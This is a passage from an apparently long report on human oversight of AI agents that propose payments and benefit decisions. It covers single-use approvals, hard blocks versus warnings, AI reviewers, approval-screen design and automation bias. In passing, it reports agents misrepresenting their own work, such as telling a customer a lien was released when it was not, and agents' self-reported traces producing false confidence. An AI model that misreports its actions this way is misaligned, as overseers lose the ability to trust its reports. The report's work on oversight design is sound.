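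Allowing each approval to be used only once prevents a common kind of duplicate payment. If the connection fails after an agent sends a payment but before the bank replies, the agent has no confirmation that the payment went through, and trying again may pay the supplier twice. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it sends anything, so the second attempt fails. Someone then has to find out what happened to the first payment before approving another.

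EffectMatch also compares the changes an action made with the changes somebody approved. For example, marking an invoice as paid might trigger a notice to the supplier that nobody approved. On 206 business tasks, the system let every correct run finish and stopped every incorrect change the researchers tested. They chose which faults to test, so the result is weak evidence of how the system handles faults they did not think of.

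Withdrawing an old approval can take time, and payments may fall due in the meantime. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money is then at risk. Suppose a company approves one payout of $12,000 and three of $4,000. Each payout has one alternative recipient, and a rule allows at most one recipient to change. The company then changes the recipient of the $12,000, but the payment system cannot yet verify the change.

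The company might cap payments to alternative recipients at $12,000, the lowest cap that still allows the largest payout to change. In the worst case, the old recipient gets $12,000 and the other three alternatives get $4,000 each, so the full $24,000 goes to the wrong people. If the company instead allows only one payment to an alternative, the worst case is $12,000 plus $4,000, or $16,000. Limiting the number of changes can protect more money than limiting their value. If the system can verify the current plan before every payment falls due, the risk is zero.

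The system should refuse a payment when it finds no matching approval or cannot check for one, for example because the approval database is offline. *AI-GRACE* blocks new payments whenever a required control fails or the system cannot keep a lasting record. A benefits agency needs a plan for such outages, because families cannot wait for them to end. It could keep a protected copy of existing approvals and continue making the payments they cover, while new decisions wait.

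Payments that an organisation never allows should be blocked before they reach an approver. *Trident* (2026) describes a monitor that automatically blocks any action outside an organisation's basic policy. If an action is within that policy but goes beyond what the current task allows, the monitor sends it to a person, who can approve that exact action once. The person can also add a rule that lasts until the task ends, such as allowing payments to a named supplier.

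The payment system should also write its own log, which the agent cannot edit. TechInformed reports that the agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes through, and want independent monitoring to compare agents' reports with system records. An agent can damage a record by mistake. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to update a review note but keep its statement that the supporting papers were already attached for a colleague's decision. That statement disappeared in 31 of 32 attempts. In another task, an agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck, when the agent had only asked a colleague to release it.

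These measures ensure that the payment sent is the one somebody approved. The approved payment can still be wrong, so an organisation also needs limits and checks on what people and agents can propose.

### The order for $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value of the basket. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, made up of separate orders for 349 different stocks.

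Two UK regulators fined the firm in 2024, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explain how the order got through. The trader checked the size of the basket using a field that normally displayed its value. But the price feed for that field was down, so the software used a price of minus 1. The field displayed minus 58 million, which looked close enough to the figure the trader expected.

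A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed by clicking "Override soft warnings". A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

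| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard blocks stopped them** | 58 | $248 billion |
| **The trading system did not accept them** | 7 | $7 billion |
| **They began to trade, then controls suspended them** | 242 | $163 billion |
| **They kept trading until the trader cancelled** | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. The trading system had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by then because it was selling in small portions over the day. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The desk covering for the usual monitoring team did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of its alerts, emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled.

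The hard blocks applied to each share separately, with a limit of $2 billion. The 349 orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most passed. The London desk had no hard block on the value of the whole basket, although the firm's New York desk had used one since 2013. According to the FCA, such a block would have cancelled every order before any reached the market. The London desk added one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the error.

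### When to block and when to warn

A hard block is the right choice where no legitimate payment would cross the limit, or where the few that do can wait. A soft warning makes sense where legitimate exceptions are common and the person who reads it has the facts to judge them. Many cases fall in between, and for those the system can hold the payment until a second person lifts the block. For a payments office, the choices might look like this:

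| Finding | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **No approval matches the payment** | Hard block | No exception is legitimate |
| **The system cannot calculate the payment's value** | Hard block until the data returns | Nobody can judge an unknown amount |
| **The batch is three times larger than any in the past two years** | Hold until a second person lifts it | It may be genuine, but it can wait an hour |
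| **The invoice is 3% above the order** | Soft warning | A delivery fee often explains it |

The second row comes from the London error. The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket, and the order triggered it. But the system had no price data, so the warning showed only that the value could not be found, and it appeared at the bottom of the list of 711 warnings.

Limits should apply to the total as well as to each item, since an agent that misreads one instruction may produce hundreds of normal-sized payments. The desk also needs a lower limit that prompts a second person to review the order, because the new $4 billion block would still let through a basket 60 times larger than the one the trader intended.

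People also loosen limits and forget them. The firm had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% when the pandemic made markets volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders had changed a maximum-value limit in another system 985 times in about a year without the approval that the firm's policy required. Changing a limit can do more harm than any one payment, so limit changes should need approval too.

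### Checks with fixed rules

A deterministic check is a fixed rule in ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same data. It costs almost nothing to run and fatigue doesn't affect it, so organisations should use deterministic checks for anything they can write down as a rule.

The standard automated check in accounts departments compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. In the laptop example, the order was for 40 laptops at €800 each, and the invoice for €32,000 matches it. If the delivery record shows 30 laptops, the software can calculate that only €24,000 is due and hold the payment. This works only if whoever receives the goods counts them and enters the correct number.

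A duplicate check looks for an earlier payment with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. It should ignore spaces, dashes and leading zeros, because one clerk may type "INV-0417" and another "INV 417". A match on supplier and amount alone should raise a warning without blocking the payment, since rent and subscriptions repeat every month.

After Bithumb paid out bitcoin instead of won, South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced new requirements for cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2026. One of the main requirements is software that automatically blocks a payout if its unit or quantity differs from the plan. A check on quantity alone would have missed Bithumb's error, because only the unit was wrong. Exchanges will also have to keep high-risk payouts in separate accounts and have a third party cross-check each payment when staff enter it. Larger payments will need authorisation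 from more senior staff, and some will need it from several people.

A payee check compares the name on the receiving account with the name in the supplier file. A clear mismatch should block the payment, but a near match such as "J. Smith Ltd" and "John Smith Limited" needs a person to review it. The check can catch a mistyped account number that belongs to somebody else, but not a false supplier entered in the file under the thief's own name.

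Software should also check the combined effect of several steps. In another Bank-World task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns after deducting processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again as separate items. Most of these attempts left the customer $344.20 short. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but a rule that compares the change in the balance with the amount due would catch the error.

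Rules like these test whether records agree with one another, so they would not have caught Robodebt's faulty formula.

Automated checks also change the work left for approvers. Suppose, as before, that 60 of the 100 wrong payments are easy to spot and 40 are hard, and that an approver misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If software stops 54 of the easy errors, 6 easy and 40 hard ones reach the approver, who misses about 25. Wrong payments going out fall only from 30 to about 25, because the approver would have caught most of the easy ones anyway. The approver's catch rate drops from 70% to about 47%, and a manager who didn't know why might conclude that the approver had become careless.

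### AI reviewers

Fixed rules can't determine whether a back payment counts as monthly income, or whether a contract covers the work on an invoice. An AI reviewer, a second model that reads the documents and checks a proposal for errors, might help here. It can also check people's work. If a caseworker refuses an application because they counted a back payment as regular income, and a colleague approves the refusal, the reviewer can compare both decisions with the payslips and flag the case.

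How much a reviewer adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the maker and the approver. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine models that labelled the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

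**effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here k is the number of models and r is the correlation. Nine models give 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Two models give 1.4, and the total at that correlation can't exceed about 2.6, however many models are added. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few reviewers.

Choosing a different kind of model may help less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of general language models were correlated with those of specialised decision models, even for the more capable versions. The cause is unclear, and some apparent errors may be cases where the human graders disagreed.

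A shared error is also hard to detect from outside. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that averaging the models' answers does not remove it, and that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to recheck a payment, but agreement is weaker evidence that the payment is right.

These studies tested models as graders, on tasks very different from processing invoices and benefit claims. Bank-World's tasks were closer to that work, though it tested agents that did the tasks, not reviewers. On one task about payments to suppliers, all 32 attempts by the four models failed the same check on how much money was available, so a second model would probably have been little help as a reviewer. When the agents divided the $40,000 among partners, however, Gemini was wrong in all eight attempts and Claude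 Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol were right in all of theirs, so either would probably have been a useful reviewer for Gemini.

An organisation can improve its chances of catching errors by choosing an AI reviewer from a different company than the one that built the AI making the proposals. Like a second human approver, the reviewer should work from the original documents and reach its own answer before ordinary software compares that answer with the proposal. The reviewer should be able to hold a payment but never release one, so that a false alarm only causes a delay and an error it misses still has to pass the other checks.

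An AI review before the approver's can send obvious mistakes back to the maker and save the approver time. But an approver who reads "no problems found" may check less carefully, as people do when they can see a colleague's signature. An AI review afterwards doesn't influence the approver's judgement and also covers the approver's own mistakes. The system can get most of the benefits of both by running the AI review early and hiding the result until the approver has recorded a decision. If the two disagree, the system holds the payment while somebody takes a second look.

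In the running example, the approver passes 9,732 payments a month, of which 30 are wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer flags half of the wrong payments and 2% of the correct ones. It would then catch 15 real errors and raise 194 false alarms. If each AI review costs 5 cents and each human recheck of a flagged payment costs $4, the total is about $1,320 a month, or $88 per error caught. If the people rechecking flagged payments recognise only 70% of the real errors, the cost rises to about $126 per error caught. On the earlier figures, having a second person approve every payment cost $2,316 per error caught.

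The weakest assumption is that the reviewer flags half of the wrong payments. A person has already approved all 30, and errors that are hard for people to spot may be hard for the model too. An organisation could test this cheaply by running the reviewer on old payments it now knows to be wrong.

### When somebody deceives the approver

A payment can pass all of these checks even when the approver has been deceived into making it. Suppose a thief posing as a supplier writes to a company and asks it to pay into a new bank account. The clerk updates the supplier file, the next genuine invoice matches the order and the delivery, and the approver approves the exact payee and amount shown on the screen. An AI reviewer that reads the same letter has no better evidence than the clerk.

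Staff should confirm a supplier's request to change its bank details through a separate channel. They should call the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived, and not use a number or link from the request. Replying to the email doesn't confirm anything, because the reply may go to the thief. An urgent message that appears to come from a director needs the same check. The employee should call the director on the usual number, and the director should make it clear in advance that nobody will be in trouble for calling.

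The payment system can also enforce this step by holding all payments to a new or changed account until someone other than the person who received the request records whom they called, on what number and when. An AI agent can prepare the call sheet, but its email exchange with the supposed supplier should not count as confirmation.

A ten-minute call costs $8 at the approver's wage. Calling about all 500 monthly payments to new or changed accounts in the earlier example would cost $4,000 a month, though the company would spend less in practice because it would call only once per account. Preventing the theft of one large invoice payment would cover the calls for months.

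## Designing what the approver sees and has to do

Staff will call a supplier about a new bank account only if they know the account is new. Similarly, an approver can stop most other errors only if the screen shows enough information to recognise them. Somebody who sees "Pay Norden Office €32,000?" above two buttons can check little more than whether the sum is absurd.

### What an approver needs to judge one case

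The approver needs to see the original instruction or rule word for word, because they are deciding whether the action follows it. The screen should also show the exact action, meaning the account, amount and date that the payment software will use. It should list all the consequences, including automatic ones such as a letter that closes a claim. The approver also needs evidence from outside the agent's own account, such as the invoice itself.

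Many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents that work with files on people's computers. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the command that the agent wanted to run but not how it would affect the files. Citibank's loan software similarly warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a paper about developers who use AI coding agents, recommends a preview of what each action will change, but treats the idea that previews lead to better decisions as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

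### Four approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this information makes in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user allows messages to the auditor and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, so sending it would break the instruction. Nobody could tell that from the request alone.

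Eighty participants each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half of the proposals broke the user's instructions.

The plain prompt briefly described the action. A second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

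The last screen organised the same facts that were in the log. The user's instruction was quoted in full at the top, with the file's history and the exact action below it. Just above the buttons was one statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. Participants could open the records behind the statement, and had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the instruction.

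| Screen | Wrong proposals approved | Correct proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| **Exact details** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| **Instruction and log** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| **Same facts, organised** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Wrong approvals were 31 points lower with the organised screen than with the plain prompt, and correct approvals were 6 points lower. Participants with more information were therefore a little stricter, but mostly they were better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

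Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Participants made 29 wrong approvals when the facts were organised and 39 when they were not, but the benefit of organising them is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the estimated rate of wrong approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with organised facts, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which includes no effect. Where a breach depended on several linked steps, organising the facts made no difference, and participants approved 7 of 30 such proposals with each screen.

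The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and they saw far more bad proposals than an approver would at work. People who expect half of all proposals to be wrong probably look harder and reject more.

If the same rates held for the 10,000 monthly payments in the running example, approvers using the organised screen would let through 24 wrong payments instead of 55, but they would hold up about 1,400 correct ones instead of 825. The extra rejections would cost about $28,900 and the extra reading time about $2,250, so the organised screen would pay for itself only if each wrong payment cost more than about $1,010.

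### Why faster and surer is not safer

Many agents show an action trace, a record of the steps they took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work from such a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and the agent's tasks involved finding information on the web.

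The first study used an existing display that listed every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

The researchers then tried shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps and still make a mistake such as reading the wrong price.

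For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and compared this new display with the old one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements** | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| **Average time when participants caught an error** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

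Participants found errors faster, although there were so few of them that the time saving could be due to chance. Their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The display may have encouraged this misplaced confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong.

Doubt is useful because it prompts an approver to open the invoice or ask a colleague. Suppose an approver is about to pass 30 wrong payments in a month, doubts 12 of them and shows those to a colleague, who stops 8. The other 22 go out. If a new display leaves the approver doubting only 3, and the colleague stops 2, 28 go out, even though the approver's own judgement is no worse. A manager who compared the displays by speed and staff confidence would choose the new one.

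Better displays don't always produce false confidence. In the four-screen experiment, participants' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the organised screen than with the log. This may be because the organised screen showed facts from software that recorded the agent's actions separately, rather than from the agent's own description of them.

### Explanations that persuade when the agent is wrong

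Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The explanations were equally persuasive whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

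Averaged over all decisions, the explanations helped by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). But they did more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than about three and a half times as bad as overruling correct advice.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent gave coherent reasons for disagreeing with a fraud model's verdict, but the reasons created misplaced confidence and did not reflect better judgement. Shortening the explanation may not help much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment with tutors and online participants, wrong AI suggestions misled people whether they were shown as a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text.

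Confidence scores can also discourage checking. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. An organisation can still use an agent's confidence to decide which cases need approval, but it should probably not show the approver the score.

The best counterexample comes from a task close to administration, the review of default judgments, which US courts issue against people who do not respond to a lawsuit, often over a debt. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 100 debt cases in which a Californian court had granted a default judgment. It found 37 with errors that needed amendment, four in which the court should have reduced the judgment, and four with major defects.

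*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. They generally did better than either unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone. The assistant made a separate recommendation on each requirement, which may have helped, because a specific recommendation is easier to check than a general account of why a case is sound.

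### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

An approver who decides before seeing the agent's answer cannot simply adopt it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In one of the three cases, the AI system's assessment contradicted the evidence. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

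The advantage largely disappeared once the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. A second experiment, with 260 people, found the same pattern.

The system therefore has to keep the approver's early judgement and compare it with the agent's answer, and somebody else should settle any difference, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. If the approver can revise that judgement after seeing the agent's answer, much of the benefit of asking for it early may be lost.

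Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer also has drawbacks. When the AI was right, people in the first experiment did better if they had seen its answer beforehand, though this did not recur in the larger experiment. In a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, summarised in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), requiring people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI, but people preferred and trusted the designs without this requirement. To limit the burden, an organisation could ask approvers for only the fact that decides the case, such as the amount due or the claimant's monthly income.

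An easier change is to reorder what the approver sees on the screen. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. Rating products is very different from approving payments, but putting the invoice above the agent's summary takes almost no effort.

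### Typing the amount again

Having to retype a number makes people look at it, which clicking "Confirm" does not. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order treatment for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial in which some staff had to confirm the patient's identity with one click, while others had to retype the patient's initials, gender and age. The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and retyping reduced them by 41%. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35% fall over eight weeks after one hospital introduced a similar step, but it could compare this only with the hospital's earlier results.

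The trial counted orders that somebody cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient, so it missed errors that nobody noticed. The people who retyped the details were placing the orders themselves, and an approver who checks someone else's work might benefit less or more from retyping.

If an approver takes ten seconds to retype the amount and part of the account number from an invoice, doing this for all 10,000 payments costs about $1,330 a month in wages. Doing it only for the 500 payments to new or changed accounts costs about $67.

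The software should not make it easy for the approver to clear a mismatch without checking the original document. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) asked 412 students to find errors in data. Double entry again worked best, but where errors remained, the students had made the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet. The researchers suggest having a new person resolve mismatches.

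Extra steps can also lead to workarounds. US hospital safety guidance used to recommend that staff open only one patient's record at a time. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this advice was dropped because the restriction did not reduce errors, and some staff got round it by using colleagues' log-ins. An approver in a hurry who has to retype an amount will probably copy and paste it, so the field should refuse pasted text.

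Some improvements need no extra effort from the approver. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined about 2.56 million hospital orders and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the screen displayed the patient's photograph. A payment screen could show the supplier's last few payments, which would make an unfamiliar account or an unusual amount easier to spot.

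### Making approval and rejection equally easy

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* argues that a system encourages approval if rejecting takes more effort than approving. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *SimClinician* (2025) found that requiring an extra confirmation step to overrule an AI system reduced some kinds of override by two to three percentage points, but it used simulated clinicians.

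In Catalonia, officials confirm or change the ratings of RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. A different person must validate any change to a rating, and this extra effort may discourage disagreement. But the officials probably also don't know how often the system is wrong, so nobody can tell how much the extra effort matters.

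Equal effort means that approving and rejecting take the same number of steps and neither is selected in advance. A third button should let the approver ask for more information, because someone who has doubts but can't prove an error may otherwise approve.

If only rejections need a reason, approving is the quickest way to finish. Approvers could instead have to give a short reason for either decision, citing a piece of evidence such as "delivery note, line 2". No experiment seems to have tested whether this catches more errors, and some approvers will type "OK" every time. Giving reasons for all 10,000 payments, at 15 seconds each, would cost $2,000 a month, so the requirement makes more sense for decisions that could do serious harm.

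Important evidence should be on the screen, not behind a link. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acted as loan officers. They wanted the AI's predictions, but when fairness conflicted with their financial incentives, they avoided explanations that would have made them face the conflict. A benefits officer with a target for closing cases may have a similar reason not to open a linked payslip.

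### Marking missing evidence as missing

An empty space on a screen can mean either that a check found nothing wrong or that nobody did it. In the action-trace studies, participants valued the display that showed what the agent had failed to find. One said that the other displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The screen should therefore distinguish "The delivery note lists 30 laptops" from "No delivery note found".

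The software behind the organised screen in the four-screen experiment makes this distinction by classifying each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 actions that broke a user's instructions. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Blocking every unknown is safe but can stop a lot of legitimate work. When the researchers withheld some of the records, agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. Sending unknown cases to an approver, with a note of what information is missing, would let more of that work continue.

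### Screens for one payment and one refusal

Suppose an institution orders 40 laptops with 16 GB of memory at €800 each. All 40 arrive, but 10 have only 8 GB. The automated check passes the €32,000 invoice because the number of laptops matches. The rows below are in the same order as the items on the good screen, from top to bottom.

| | Bad screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | None | "40 laptops, 16 GB memory, €800 each. Pay for items delivered as ordered." |
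| **Evidence** | "Invoice matches order and delivery. Confidence: 98%." | The order, invoice and delivery note side by side. The note lists 30 laptops with 16 GB and 10 with 8 GB |
| **Missing evidence** | None | "No reply from the supplier about the 8 GB laptops." |
| **Approver's first step** | None | Type the amount due, which the system then locks |
| **Action and consequence** | "Pay Norden Office €32,000?" | "Pay €32,000 to Norden Office, account ending 4417, today. This pays the order in full, and the bank may be unable to recall it." |
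| **Choices** | A large "Approve" button, and a small "Reject" link that opens a form | "Pay", "Do not pay" and "Ask for more", each with one short reason |

The agent's statement on the bad screen is more misleading because it is true of the number of laptops. On the good screen, an approver who reads the delivery note types €24,000 for the 30 correct laptops. The agent's figure is €32,000, so the payment is held while a colleague compares the two figures.

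Suppose a woman earns $1,400 a month and received a one-off back payment of $700 in March. The agent counts both as monthly income and proposes to refuse her food benefits.

| | Bad screen | Good screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | None | "Count regular monthly income. Leave out one-off payments. The limit is $1,800." |
| **Evidence** | "Monthly income is $2,100, which is over the limit." | Payslips for January to March, each with $1,400 in wages. March also has $700 marked "back pay" |
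| **Missing evidence** | None | "Nobody has asked the claimant about the $700." |
| **Officer's first step** | None | Enter the monthly income before the agent's figure appears |
| **Action and consequence** | "Approve recommendation?" | "Refuse the claim, close the case and send the letter tomorrow. The claimant would go without about $250 a month." |
| **Choices** | "Approve" takes one click, and "Override" needs a written justification | "Refuse benefit", "Award benefit" and "Ask the claimant", each with one short reason |

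The buttons on the good screen name the outcome because "Approve" is ambiguous here. An officer in a hurry could click it thinking she was approving the woman's claim when she was approving the refusal.

These screens combine features that researchers have mostly tested separately. They also take longer to use than a plain prompt, so an office with 10,000 payments a month and one approver would have to reserve the full screen for the payments most worth reviewing.

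## Keeping approvers attentive when most proposals are correct

A good screen helps only if the approver reads it. In the running example, 99 of every 100 payments are correct, so an approver who has just passed ninety good invoices has little reason to expect a problem with the next one. Approvers tend to check less thoroughly over a long run of correct cases because they get tired, fall into habits, and learn that checking rarely turns anything up.

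### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People who search luggage X-rays for weapons, or mammograms for tumours, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. The effect may be larger or smaller for people who approve invoices, because reading an invoice is not a visual search. But simple arithmetic suggests why it would occur in a payments office too.

Suppose that one warning sign, an invoice that looks slightly unlike the supplier's earlier ones, appears on 60% of wrong payments and 3% of correct ones. For 10,000 payments, the results depend on how often the agent makes mistakes:

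| Share of payments that are wrong | Wrong payments with the sign | Correct payments with the sign | Chance that a payment with the sign is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 600 | 270 | 69% |
| **1%** | 60 | 297 | 17% |
| **0.1%** | 6 | 300 | 2% |

When 10% of payments are wrong, an approver who follows up the warning sign finds an error about two times in three. When only 1% are wrong, the sign is a false alarm five times out of six, so an approver may reasonably start to ignore it.

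Ignoring a sign of error can still be a costly mistake. Suppose each wrong payment loses $2,000 and each needless enquiry costs $50. At an error rate of 1%, following up every sign prevents $120,000 of losses and wastes $14,850. At 0.1%, it prevents $12,000 and wastes $15,000, so the approver would be right to ignore the sign. The difficulty at 1% is that the approver has to put up with the fruitless enquiries, while the organisation gets the savings.

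The rare-error effect can also cancel out improvements in the agent. If the agent's error rate on 10,000 monthly payments falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the approver's catch rate falls from 70% to 40% because errors have become rarer, 30 wrong payments still go out each month. An organisation that tracked only the agent's error rate would think it had halved the number of wrong payments going out.

For the same reason, catch rates from experiments such as the four-screen one, where half of the proposals were wrong, are probably too optimistic.

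### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias takes two forms in an approval step. An approver may accept a wrong proposal despite having evidence against it, as when a benefits officer sees "back pay" on a payslip but trusts the agent's income figure. Or the approver may overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. Complacency is a related habit in which the approver stops looking at the evidence, usually because the system has been right for a long time. A better screen is more likely to help an officer who reads the payslip and defers to the agent than one who never opens it.

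BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans, with and without an AI system. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the system, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

In every 100 readings, the clinicians made about 13 mistakes alone and fewer than 4 with the AI system, and automation bias accounted for fewer than 2 of those. Automation bias alone is therefore no reason to take such a tool away from people. It is more worrying for an approval gate, which exists to stop the system's errors. An approver who accepts those errors adds little, however accurate the approver and the agent are together on average.

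Reminding people of their duty may not help much. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts also describes, telling participants that they were responsible for the final decision made no difference. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did help, probably because a single score gives people nothing to disagree with.

An attentive approver may also approve a wrong decision because they are content with it. Some of the professionals who followed discriminatory recommendations in the European Commission's experiments may have been reading carefully, in which case shorter shifts and smaller queues would not have helped.

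### How much time each case gets

Suppose a proper review takes three minutes, rather than the five assumed earlier. Reviewing 10,000 payments a month then takes 500 hours. A full-time approver works about 160 hours a month, so in theory the job needs just over three people.

In practice the organisation needs more approvers, because nobody can read invoices closely for eight hours a day. If approvers review invoices for five hours a day and spend the rest of their time on calls, queries and other work, each can do 100 hours of reviews a month, and the organisation needs five of them.

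If the agent's output grows and the number of approvers stays at five, the average time per payment falls in proportion. The time spent checking falls faster, because opening a case and recording the decision take a fixed amount of time, assumed to be 30 seconds in the table.

| Payments a month | Time per payment | Time left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 3 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
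| **15,000** | 2 minutes | 1 minute 30 seconds |
| **20,000** | 1 minute 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| **40,000** | 45 seconds | 15 seconds |

Doubling the volume cuts the time for checking by 60% and doubles the number of errors. At 20,000 payments a month and an error rate of 1%, 200 payments are wrong. If the approvers still caught 70% of them, 60 would go out. If the rush lowered their catch rate to 50%, 100 would go out, more than three times as many as before the volume doubled.

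The check can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. For example, a manager might connect the agent to a second office's invoices. The approvers still clear the queue every day, and the only visible change is that they seem more productive.

### Doctors who signed denials in seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

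At about 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials over two months took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, the full-time work of 47 doctors for those two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period, or about 3,000 per working day.

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna lists the conditions for which it will pay for certain tests and treatments, and software picks out claims that don't match. Former employees said the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

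A review of 1.2 seconds is too short for boredom to explain. According to Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, nobody was supposed to read the files, because reading them cost too much. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims than to question them.

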